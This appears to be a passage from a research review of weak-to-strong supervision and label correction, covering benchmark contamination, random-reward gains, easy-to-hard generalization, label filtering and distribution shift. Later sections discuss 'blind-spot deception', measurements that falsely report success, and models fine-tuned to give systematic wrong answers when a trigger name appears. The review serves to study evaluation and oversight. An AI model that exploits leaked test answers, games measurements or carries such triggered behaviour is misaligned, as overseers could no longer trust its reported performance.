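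In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested for such memories by giving models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reproduced the rest of the problem word for word for 54.6% of the set and correctly answered 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and correctly answered 2%.

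More recent models can be worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. It counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question and reference answer without having been shown them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of the main GPQA set. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base the shares were 9%, 0.8% and zero. Marking all leaked items wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. This adjustment is harsh because the model might have solved some of those items anyway. In a test of label correction, dropping the leaked cases from every run would be fairer.

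Removing exact copies of the hidden cases from the training data is not enough to prevent leaks. Spiesberger (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data used to post-train Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public, for items with the same meaning as test items. Every problem in MBPP, another programming benchmark, had such duplicates. Training on duplicates at realistic rates raised accuracy on other items from the same benchmark by 10 to 11 points, with little improvement on similar benchmarks. A hidden case can therefore become easier even if the student has never seen that case or its answer.

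The benefit of leaked answers can fade before a model is tested. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted test questions early in pretraining and found that further training could erase the benefit, except perhaps for questions repeated 144 times. But *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that later fine-tuning could revive a benefit that had seemed to disappear, raising scores by up to 4 points. Most tests of label correction fine-tune the student. The student could therefore show little sign of remembering the answers before fine-tuning, and any answers that fine-tuning brings back would be credited to the correction.

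### When random rewards raise the score

A higher score can easily mislead, as experiments in reinforcement learning for mathematics show. In this kind of training, a model writes solutions to practice problems, and the rewarded solutions become more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the reward for a correct answer with a coin toss. The MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B still rose by 21.4 points. It rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded only wrong answers, and by 29.1 when they rewarded correct ones. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little or nothing from the false rewards, and some got worse.

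Wu and colleagues blamed contamination. They generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data, and on these only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They argued that a limit on the size of each training update explains how random rewards could elicit memorised answers. An update may raise the probability of a word by at most a fifth of its current value. A word with a probability of 0.5 reaches this limit at 0.6, but one at 0.85 never does, because its limit would be 1.02 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen words that are already likely, which on MATH-500 often belong to a memorised answer.

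Shao and colleagues consider a habit of the Qwen models more important: they often work through a problem by writing code without running it. Solutions with code were right 61% of the time and those without it 28%, and false rewards made the habit more common. Contamination may still have contributed. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. On the 2025 contest, which was written after the models' training data ended, the weak and false rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each contest has 30 problems, so this comparison is rough.

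Later work makes it unlikely that contamination is the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic, using versions of an OLMo model saved at different points in its training. Even when they replaced the questions with random text, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, as long as the instruction to solve a mathematics problem stayed in place. They concluded that training can bring out a model's existing abilities without providing information about which answers are right.

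The results of Mao and colleagues also show why researchers shouldn't report only the best run. In one setting, the best of 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain was only 4.5 points. Choosing the best run to report would mean using the test labels.

Whatever the mechanism, a student can improve after training on labels that contain no information. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with the weak labels shuffled among the training cases. If the student improves as much as before, the improvement did not come from the information in the labels. A low score after training on shuffled labels is less informative, because ordinary training on them can harm a student in ways that random rewards may not.

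### A sealed-label protocol

Most of these leaks can be closed by a procedure that the company could follow with its old changes:

1. Use hard changes newer than the student's training data, including any data from later fine-tuning. Check for memories by showing the student part of each case, and look for reworded copies of older cases.
2. Give the hidden labels to someone outside the team. This person also runs the full-range control and the ceiling, which need gold labels for other hard changes.
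3. Tune the method using a lower cut-off inside the trusted subset. For example, treat the longest 150 of the 500 trusted changes as if their labels were hidden, and choose the settings that work best on them after training with the other 350. Then run the method with all 500.
4. Write down the final settings, the comparison runs, the number of random seeds and the rules for excluding cases. Include a baseline that trains on every gold label used for tuning.
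5. Score all the runs once. Anyone who changes the method after seeing the results needs a new hidden set.

This procedure will usually produce lower scores. Settings that work for medium-length changes may be wrong for the longest ones, and nobody will be able to correct them. Burns and colleagues gained 10 points of recovery by stopping training at the right moment, which gives a rough idea of how much lower the scores could be. Tuning will also be imprecise, because an accuracy of 85% measured on 150 cases has a margin of error of almost 6 points either way.

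If the team scores only once and finds a bug after opening the labels, it has used up its hidden set. It could keep half of the 1,000 cases in reserve, but the margin of error on a score of 74% would then grow from 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points.

New problems are the hardest part to supply. A contest with 30 questions has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points around a score of 50%. Generated arithmetic is unlimited and clean, but it covers a narrow skill. New cases also lack the years of human results used to rank difficulty, and their gold labels have been checked less. The company is better placed than most researchers because its private code is less likely to be in anyone's training data. But any set of new problems will be too old to test some later model, so the researchers will have to collect another.

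## Results when models learn only from easy gold labels

The company could also ignore the small model's marks and train the strong student only on the 500 short code changes that engineers have judged, then use it on the long ones. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind on exam questions, mathematics and chess. They withhold the gold labels of the hard cases, as in a test of label correction, but they use no weak labels. The results therefore show how well models trained on easy cases handle hard ones without any label correction.

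Studies can compare a student trained only on easy gold labels with an untrained student or with one trained on hard gold labels. In the scoring example, the untrained student was right on 68% of the hidden changes, and the student trained on hard labels was right on 90%. If training on easy labels alone brought the student to 72%, that would be a 4-point gain over no training, but only 18% of the 22-point gain from hard labels. Some studies make the first comparison and others make the second, which accounts for part of their disagreement.

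### Better on average, no better on the hardest cases

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes from the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles rated below a cut-off, testing six cut-offs from 800 to 1,300. Even with the lowest cut-off, the fine-tuned models did better over the whole test set than the same models without fine-tuning. But on puzzles rated above 2,000, fine-tuning brought no improvement and sometimes made the models slightly worse.

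Burns and colleagues broke the scores down by puzzle rating and found that the models generally beat their untrained versions on puzzles somewhat harder than any they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On the hardest puzzles, the trained models did worse than the untrained ones. If the company tested its student only on changes slightly longer than the ones it had trained on, it could see an improvement and not notice that the student had got worse on much longer changes.

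On language tasks, with training sets of equal size, accuracy generally rose as Burns and colleagues included cases that only larger models got right. Even when every label was correct, training on easy cases alone did not fully match training on a mixture of easy and hard ones. Large models still often did well when trained only on easy cases. Smaller models' accuracy rose at first and then fell, usually once the training cases became too hard for the model to learn. These scores cover test cases of every difficulty, so they are weaker evidence about performance on hard cases than the chess scores are.

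Preliminary results looked better when GPT-4 ranked the cases by difficulty. Students trained on only the easiest 30% or 50% of cases generalized very well. But Burns and colleagues warned that GPT-4's rankings might be noisy, which would let hard cases into the training set and inflate the results.

### Nearly as good as hard labels

Hase and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion by comparing easy labels with hard ones. They used four sets of questions and divided each in several ways, including these:

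| Dataset | Questions | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 4,521 | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU (five science and mathematics subjects) | 1,746 | High school | College |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 2,290 | 1 or 2 reasoning steps | 4 or 5 steps |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 8,792 | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

Their main model was Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, and they repeated the experiments with other models of 7 billion parameters or more. They taught the models by putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, training a linear probe on the model's activations, or fine-tuning with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

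Hase and colleagues found that easy labels usually achieved 70% to 100% recovery, measured from the untrained model, across all seven of their difficulty measures. They suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge and skills the model already has, and that this works in much the same way whatever the difficulty of the examples.

The prompting results make that explanation plausible. Ten solved questions cannot teach a model much chemistry, but they can show it what the task is and what form the answer should take, and easy questions do that about as well as hard ones. If the explanation is right, the result is less encouraging for hard cases that need something the model has not already learned.

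Hase and colleagues describe earlier studies in which easy data gave worse results. BERT models, which are much smaller and older, performed worse on commonsense questions after training on easy data, and GPT-3 did better with complex examples in its prompt than with simple ones. Hase and colleagues also saw signs that performance may start to decline once the gap between training and test difficulty is large enough.

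If each easy label is slightly less useful than a hard one, that may not matter when easy labels are cheaper or more accurate. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data could beat training on hard data when a fixed budget bought more easy data, or when the hard data contained more labelling errors. They cite evidence that people who have or are studying for a PhD can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialized physics problems wrong. If short changes can teach the student what it needs, the company's engineers might do better to review another 500 of them than to spend the same weeks on a few long changes whose verdicts they would doubt.

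### Ten levels instead of two

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, from November 2025, challenged these findings with a finer test. The researchers used their model-based difficulty ranking to divide each of six datasets into ten equal levels. They fine-tuned a model on one level, tested it on the other nine, and subtracted the scores it had before fine-tuning. They repeated this for every level with seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, for a total of 420 training runs and 3,780 comparisons.

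The gains were largest when the training and test levels were close in difficulty. They shrank as the gap widened, and eventually the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest level did well on neighbouring levels but deteriorated quickly from the sixth level up. Training on the hardest levels had a similar effect on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where it made models worse at the easy questions.

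Two datasets departed from this pattern. On ARC, training at any one level made almost no difference to results at the others. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across levels, but the Llama models mostly did not.

Most of the datasets have few questions at each level, so a score at any one level is imprecise. The table gives the number of questions per level and the margin of error for a score of 50%.

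| Dataset | Questions | Questions per level | 95% margin of error at one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1,203 | 3 points |
| BBH | 5,250 | 525 | 4 points |
| MATH | 1,324 | 132 | 9 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 132 | 9 points |
| ARC | 1,170 | 117 | 9 points |
| MuSR | 756 | 76 | 11 points |

Comparing two models question by question often narrows these margins, but a loss of a few points on MuSR at a single level still means little, and the researchers used only one random seed. The evidence is the pattern, which recurs across model sizes and in both families. It is most convincing on MMLU-Pro and BBH, where each level has hundreds of questions. On two other datasets, which had fewer than 55 training questions per level, the models showed no meaningful sign of learning the task.

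### Harder because longer

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) found, in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, that training on easy planning problems helped models with harder ones. They gave models everyday tasks made of steps, some of which can run in parallel, and asked for the shortest possible total time. Mowing a lawn, for example, starts with fetching the mower (5 minutes). Checking the fuel (5 minutes) and checking the parts (15 minutes) can then happen at the same time, followed by starting the mower (5 minutes) and mowing (60 minutes). The answer is 85 minutes, the total time for the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

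Lin and colleagues measured complexity by counting the steps and the ordering rules between them, which comes to about 10 for the lawn. They trained Qwen models on the 802 tasks with a complexity of 14 or less and tested them at every level. They compared four ways of training:

- reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each task
- fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model
- fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions
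- fine-tuning on final answers alone, without any working.

Reinforcement learning generalized best. Both kinds of fine-tuning on worked solutions also improved the harder tasks, and only fine-tuning on bare answers failed to.

A harder planning task needs the same procedure as an easy one, applied to more steps. The company's long changes may differ from short ones in more than length, because their flaws could come from interactions that a short change cannot contain. The main experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests what can happen when more than length changes. They trained models on planning problems written as graphs or code, then tested them on versions in ordinary language. The improvement mostly failed to carry over, although the underlying procedure was identical. After training on graphs, a small model given a task in words added up all the times, which would give 90 minutes for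 the lawn task.

### Judging answers instead of producing them

Easy labels can also be used to train an evaluator, a model that scores answers written by another model. This may generalize to hard problems better than training a model to answer, because recognizing a good solution is often easier than finding one. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 20% of its attempts. If the attempts were independent, 16 of them would include at least one correct solution 97% of the time. An evaluator that always picked out a correct solution when there was one would raise accuracy from 20% to 97%, without training the answering model on hard problems.

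In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained evaluators on easy mathematics problems and used them to guide models on harder ones. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, models fine-tuned to answer easy problems did not necessarily do well on harder ones, but the evaluators could do well on them. In reinforcement learning, training on only the easy tasks could work better than training on all of them. The later experiments with ten difficulty levels tested only fine-tuning on answers and solutions, so they do not contradict the finding about evaluators.

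### Why the findings differ

The experiments differ in at least four ways that could affect the result.

| Experiment | Who or what sets the difficulty | Training | Comparison | Result on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Human players | Fine-tuning, usually on 50,000 puzzles | Untrained model | Equal or slightly worse |
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human measures | Prompting, probes, light fine-tuning | Hard-label training | 70% to 100% recovery |
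| Sun and colleagues | Human measures | Reinforcement learning with an evaluator | Training on all tasks | Sometimes better |
| *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* | Thousands of models | Full fine-tuning on one level of ten | Untrained model | Gains nearby, losses far away |
| Lin and colleagues | Size of the problem | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Untrained model | Better, except with bare answers |

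The choice of comparison can make similar results look contradictory. Suppose an older model answers 60% of the hard questions correctly without training, 67% after easy training and 70% after hard training. A newer one scores 69%, 68% and 70%. Easy training comes within 3 points of hard training for the older model and within 2 points for the newer one. But compared with no training, easy training recovers 70% of the gain from hard training in the older model and lowers the newer model's score. This may partly explain why the two studies' findings differ. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model with no instruction training, which had more to gain from a few examples than the instruction-tuned models in the later study. Some of the test questions may also have been in those models' earlier training data, which would raise their starting scores further.

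But the comparison cannot explain all the results. In the experiments with ten difficulty levels, training on hard questions often improved scores on hard questions, while training on very easy ones could lower them.

The measure of difficulty may hide that advantage. Human ratings agree poorly with what is hard for models, so a group that people rate as hard will contain many questions that are easy for a model. Suppose such questions make up 60% of the hard group, and both easy and hard training raise the score on them by 10 points. On the other 40%, which are hard for the model, easy training lowers the score by 2 points and hard training raises it by 4. Overall, easy training gains 5.2 points and hard training 7.6, a recovery of 68%. On the questions that are hard for the model, the recovery is −50%.

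Hase and colleagues can answer that their result also held for a difficulty measure based on models' performance, and that gold labels become unavailable when cases are too hard for humans. The company cares about average accuracy on all the changes that engineers cannot judge, including those that are easy for the student. But it also needs to know whether the student fails on a particular subset of these changes, and an average over human-rated difficulty will not show that.

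Another explanation given in the ten-level study is that coarse splits may compare levels that are close together. This seems less persuasive for the measures on which Hase and colleagues left out the middle 40% of the range. Their easy and hard groups were then about seven tenths of the scale apart on average, and the MMLU-Pro scores had already worsened at five tenths. It may matter more that Hase and colleagues drew their training questions from a wider band of difficulty. A model trained on only one tenth of the range is under little pressure to learn anything that applies outside it. This is a guess, because the ten-level study did not test mixtures of levels.

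The results may also depend on how heavily the researchers trained the model. Prompting and probes leave the model's weights unchanged, while full fine-tuning changes all of them. In the ten-level study, the researchers fine-tuned on each small training set for five passes. Burns and colleagues note that fine-tuning often works well on familiar kinds of data but poorly on unfamiliar ones, sometimes worse than prompting the model without fine-tuning. In the ten-level study, fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model much worse. The researchers fixed this by using correct solutions written by models from the same families instead. Some losses on distant levels may therefore reflect damage from fine-tuning rather than a limit on what models can learn from easy questions.

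The content of the training answers may also explain the results. In the planning experiments, models improved on hard tasks after training that involved working, but not after training on bare answers. The ten-level results loosely fit this explanation. GSM8K answers include the calculation, and the Qwen models improved across levels on that dataset. ARC answers are single letters, and the models did not generalize across levels. The Llama models are an exception, since they mostly failed to generalize on GSM8K as well.

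The reinforcement learning method that Lin and colleagues used learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt succeeds. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 attempts will succeed in about 44% of cases, whereas a problem it solves half the time will almost always produce both successes and failures. This may explain why Pikus and colleagues (2025), whose work the ten-level study also describes, got the best results from training on the hardest examples. Problems that are easy for people can still be useful for this kind of training if the model sometimes gets them wrong.

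### What a correction model can expect

Several correction methods include a model trained on easy gold labels. The evidence suggests that such a model will help most just above the difficulty cut-off and could do harm far above it. For the company, the danger is that the corrector will override good labels on the longest changes with unwarranted confidence.

Researchers should therefore compare the corrector with the untrained student at every level of difficulty, not only on the whole hidden set. If a corrector trained on short changes is right on 64% of the longest ones and the untrained student on 68%, the company should use the untrained student there. It could also reduce this loss of accuracy by training a probe instead of fine-tuning the whole model, or by teaching the model to explain its verdicts. The results above make both worth trying, but neither is proven to work.

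An evaluator's advantage may disappear when the labels are simply "safe" and "unsafe", because deciding whether the label "safe" is correct is the same task as deciding whether the change is safe. Checking is easier only if the label comes with something else to examine, such as a written argument from the small model about which functions the change affects. The company might benefit more from a weak supervisor that gives reasons, even if its labels are no more accurate.

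A lower cut-off inside the trusted subset helps with choosing settings and can also give the company an early warning. The company could train a corrector on the shortest 250 changes, test it on the other 250 in five bands of increasing length, and compare it with the untrained student in each band. If the gain shrinks steadily as the changes get longer, the company has reason to expect little or no gain beyond the original cut-off. With 50 changes in a band, a score of 80% has a margin of error of 11 points, so only a steep decline would be clear. A gain that stays level would be weaker evidence, since the chess models also kept improving on puzzles somewhat harder than their training puzzles before they fell behind.

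## Results for methods that correct or filter weak labels

A student trained only on easy gold labels doesn't use the weak labels on the hard cases, although some of those labels are right. How well a method can use them depends largely on the mistakes the weak supervisor makes there. The company's small model may make the same mistakes on long changes as on short ones, only more often, so a method can learn to recognize them from the trusted changes. It may also make new mistakes that don't appear in the trusted changes, such as missing interaction flaws. Filters have produced good students when the hard cases had only more of the same mistakes, though often by avoiding those cases. Results with new kinds of mistakes range from good to worse than guessing.

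### Filtering labels for competition mathematics

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a filter on one set of mathematics problems and applied it to a harder set. The filter is a small neural network that they call a neural trust function. The experiment had five steps:

1. A weak model with 1.7 billion parameters solved problems from MATH, and the researchers marked its answers using the gold labels.
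2. They trained the trust function to predict these marks. Its input is the weak model's last-layer hidden state, a list of numbers that the model computes as it writes the end of its solution.
3. The weak model solved 2,749 problems from the harder Omni-MATH, and the trust function scored each answer.
4. A larger student practised on the 416 problems with the highest scores. The reinforcement learning rewarded it for matching the weak model's answers.
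5. The researchers tested the student on AIME problems, of which the weak model could solve only 4%.

They repeated this with weak models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the students' accuracy on AIME in percent.

| Weak model | Student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| 1.7B | 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
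| 4B | 8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| 8B | 8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

With the filter, recovery was 89% to 92%, measured from the untrained student. Randomly selected labels gave 73% to 85%, so the trust function added only 0.6 to 2.4 points of accuracy. The random selection was a fairly strong baseline because the researchers drew more problems from the difficulty levels where the weak model was more often right. The trust function needed the MATH gold labels, so a company that has them could train the student on them directly, but the researchers list no run that does this.

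A second experiment gives better evidence for the filter. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had used only Qwen models in the first, but random rewards can raise those models' scores, so they switched to an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma weak model. They trained the trust function only on GSM8K's school problems, which are easier than MATH's, and used it to choose 500 of about 7,500 MATH problems. Random weak labels lowered the student's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%, while filtered ones raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% achieved with gold labels. These accuracies give a recovery of 89%, slightly below the 92% that the researchers report.

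The 95% purity reported for MATH appears to come from this second experiment, and the 69% for Omni-MATH comes from the first. High purity was much easier to reach on MATH. The Gemma model solves about 44% of such problems, so around 3,300 of its labels were probably right, and the filter had to find only 500 of them. On Omni-MATH, the researchers counted the weak model's right answers and kept somewhat fewer than that, so high purity would have required the filter to find most of the right answers in the pool.

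### Whether filtering corrects the hard labels

The filter kept mostly easy problems. The table shows its choices for the 1.7-billion-parameter weak model. An answer counts as right if either of two automatic checkers accepted it.

| Difficulty of Omni-MATH problem | Problems in the pool | Problems kept | Kept labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 67% |
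| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% |

Two thirds of the pool, or 1,847 problems, had a difficulty of 4 or more. With the small weak model, the filter kept only 51 of these problems, and about 41 of their labels were wrong. With the two larger weak models, it kept 157 and 110, and a little under half of the labels were right. An overall purity of 69% is therefore a poor guide to label accuracy on hard problems. If the filter kept the same proportion of the company's 100 hardest changes, it would keep the small model's labels on about three of them.

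Uzunoğlu and colleagues studied the effect of difficulty more closely using chess puzzles. Their weak model found the official move in only 7% of puzzles, yet 95% of the 50,000 labels that the filter kept were right. Getting that many right answers requires roughly 700,000 puzzles, and few tasks have that many examples. The filter again tended to keep easier cases. To test whether this explained its success, the researchers drew random puzzles with the same distribution of difficulty ratings and trained students on their weak labels. They also kept the filter's puzzles but replaced the weak labels with gold ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

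| Student | Random weak labels | Random weak labels, difficulty matched | Filtered weak labels | Filter's puzzles, gold labels | Random puzzles, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| 4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| 8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| 14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 39.9 |

Matching the difficulty helped the two smaller students but not the larger ones, so a preference for easy puzzles cannot explain the filter's whole benefit. Cleaner labels cannot explain all of it either, because the largest student learned more from gold labels on the filter's puzzles than on random puzzles. A run with gold labels on random puzzles of matched difficulty would help separate the two effects.

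About 5% of the labels the filter kept differed from the official move. Stockfish, a chess engine, rated many of these moves above the official ones. Restoring the official moves lowered the students' scores by 0.1 to 1.8 points. This suggests that some of the filter's apparent mistakes were improvements but contributed little to its success.

Recovery is a poor measure in the chess experiment because even wrong moves can teach a student how to write a move. The untrained students scored 0% because they rarely produced a valid move in the required format. After training on random weak labels, about 93% of which were wrong, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 38%, which already counts as 95% recovery. The trust function was also trained on puzzles from the same source as the ones it scored, so the experiment resembles a full-range control and does not test extrapolation.

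If the company only wants a student that judges long changes well, and the student does so, it may not matter whether the filter repaired any labels. But the company would then have no corrected labels for its 100 hardest changes, only the predictions of a student trained mostly on easier ones.

### Using a trust function on another task

A trust function trained on MMLU's multiple-choice questions had an average AUROC of 0.92 on five other multiple-choice datasets. One trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing, so the company could not expect a trust function trained on exam questions to work on code.

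Even the 0.92 is probably too high, because the trust function had likely trained on many of the answers it was checking. The 100,000 or so training questions distributed with MMLU come from other datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. The trust function scored at least 0.997 on OpenBookQA and the two ARC datasets, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. The overlap could also explain much of one of the best results, in which filtered labels beat random ones by an average of 6.2 points across the five datasets, with a weak model of 1 billion parameters and a student of 13 billion. About four fifths of that gain came from OpenBookQA, where accuracy was 78.8% with filtered labels and 54.2% with random ones.

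Setting the threshold is another obstacle. In the mathematics experiments with Qwen models, the researchers used gold labels from the target problems to decide how many answers to keep. They did this so that every method trained on the same number of cases, but nobody could do it on new data. For practical use, they propose choosing a threshold with a smaller set of labelled target cases. For each possible threshold, they calculate

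U = r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of labelled cases that score above the threshold, r is the share of those whose weak labels are wrong, and δ is the accepted chance that the true share exceeds U. They then pick the lowest threshold for which U stays within a chosen limit.

In their example, the researchers used 3,000 labelled chess puzzles and set both δ and the limit to 10%. The threshold kept about 16% of the puzzles, so n was about 474 and the square root was 4.9 points. To stay within the limit, at most about 5% of the kept labels could be wrong. The error rate stayed below 10% on other puzzles. However, the formula strictly applies only to a single threshold fixed in advance, and when the researchers corrected for having compared 3,000 thresholds, none qualified.

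The rule would not help the company. Even if every kept label were right, n would have to be at least 116 to bring U down to 10%. The company has only 100 of its hardest changes and no gold labels for any of them. It could satisfy the formula with short changes, but the guarantee would then cover only short changes.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

Hard cases may also look different from anything the weak supervisor has learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* simulates this by training a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and having it label corrupted ones, such as blurred images. A stronger student then trained on these labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

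The researchers also compared three datasets that had natural shifts with one that had no shift. The table gives accuracy in percent. The column for several supervisors shows results for the researchers' own method, which uses three weak models.

| Data | What changes | Weak supervisor | Student, plain training | Student, several supervisors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | Camera location | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
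| Tissue scans | Hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images | Time | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | Nothing | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

Plain training recovered about 61% of the gap when the data did not shift, but averaged only about 2% on the three shifted datasets. It did better on text. On product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers, it always improved on the supervisor, recovering between 11% and 50% of the gap.

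The method for several supervisors begins with the cases on which all the weak models agree. It then adjusts the student and the weight of each weak model together, so that the student's predictions and the weighted labels move closer to each other. The most accurate weak model usually ended up with the most weight, even though the training used no gold labels. But the method can only choose among the labels the weak models provide. In the main experiments, these models differed only in their random starting points, so they would probably share a systematic mistake, such as missing the same interaction flaw. Most of the gap to the ceiling also remained.

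Sometimes the meaning of a weak label changes. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this supervision drift in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, and define it as a change in the probability of a weak label given the same input. They studied experiments with CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool for reducing the activity of chosen genes. They had no direct measurement of how well the tool worked, so they used the change in gene activity between day 2 and day 7 as their weak label.

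A simple linear model trained on day-2 measurements predicted these labels with a rank correlation of 0.44 on held-out day-2 data. A model trained on another cell line did almost as well, at 0.40. But the first model's correlation fell to 0.01 on day-7 measurements, and more complex models also failed. The importance of the measurements had changed sharply over time, and such a change could serve as a warning sign when gold labels are unavailable.

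Shoeibi and colleagues acknowledge that this is one narrow case, and the way they built the label may explain part of the collapse. If the label is the day-7 value minus the day-2 value, it will tend to be lower when the day-2 value is high and higher when the day-7 value is high. The study also compares predictions with weak labels rather than true ones. It shows that a relationship learned in one setting can vanish in another, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in label correction.

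A student can also be confidently wrong where its supervisor is unsure. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measure the share of the student's errors that are of this kind. With a margin of 0.1, for example, an error counts if the student gives the right answer a score below 0.4 and the weak model gives it a score between 0.4 and 0.6. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure doesn't require an intention to deceive.

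These errors matter for methods that let a student's confident predictions override the supervisor's labels, because the supervisor's label does almost nothing to prevent the override. Osooli and colleagues compared four ways of training the two models, using two datasets of human preferences between chatbot replies. Of the quantities they examined, variation in the student's scores was most closely associated with blind-spot errors. This variation might be a useful warning sign, but the evidence comes from only four training methods and two datasets. The study did not test a remedy.

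### When no trusted label is wrong

In the four datasets that Roger and colleagues built in 2023, the automatic measurements of an outcome always match the truth in the easier, trusted part. The harder part includes some cases where every measurement is positive even though the outcome did not occur. The detection method may use the text of each case and its measurements.

One dataset is close to the company's problem. Each case is a short computer program with a set of tests, and the question is whether the program is correct. The trusted part contains only programs of four lines or fewer, and the researchers removed any incorrect ones that passed some of their tests. In the training data, one in nine of the longer programs that pass every test is incorrect.

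Suppose the weak label is "correct" whenever a program passes all its tests. In the trusted cases, the programs that pass are exactly the correct ones, so those cases cannot distinguish being correct from passing the tests. Neither a noise matrix nor a trust function would therefore give any reason to doubt a longer program that passes.

Roger and colleagues therefore looked for information in the harder part. One method trains a linear probe on a model's activations to distinguish trusted cases from cases where some measurements are positive and others negative. It then applies the probe to the cases where every measurement is positive. The method assumes that the model's activations are somewhat similar whether all the measurements mislead or only some do.

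The table shows how common misleading cases were in the training data and how well the methods detected them. Roger and colleagues compared the methods with simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted part of that data, and with a probe trained on the hidden gold labels.

| Dataset | Question | Misleading share of cases where all measurements are positive | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
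| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | 20% | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | Did the company reach its profit target? | 45% | The contradiction probe did best, but well below the gold-label probe |
| Text properties | Does the text meet a condition? | 9% | The contradiction probe beat the baselines, but not by enough to match the gold-label probe |
| Program correctness | Is the program right? | 11% | No method clearly beat the baselines |

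On the stories, probes trained only on the trusted cases had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rank the misleading cases above the real successes. Using such a probe to correct the labels would have been worse than leaving them uncorrected. Apparently, some feature associated with success in the trusted stories was associated with misleading measurements in the harder ones.

The paper's descriptions of the diamond results conflict. In one passage the best methods come close to the gold-label probe, and in another they fall far below it. The researchers also used the hidden gold labels to decide which methods to present in the main text, which is a small leak. The methods may have failed on programs partly because the models available at the time often could not predict whether a program would pass its tests. Still, the results were worst on the dataset that most resembles the company's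 problem.

The contradiction probe suggests that the company could collect several weak labels for each change from different sources, such as tests and a second small model. Disagreements between these labels could point to flaws that the trusted changes do not contain, but only if the sources sometimes disagreed about such flaws.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

A model may contain the right answer to a hard question even when its output is wrong. To test whether a probe could retrieve that answer, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model would accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. Mallen and colleagues built 12 such datasets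 and trained eight models on each.

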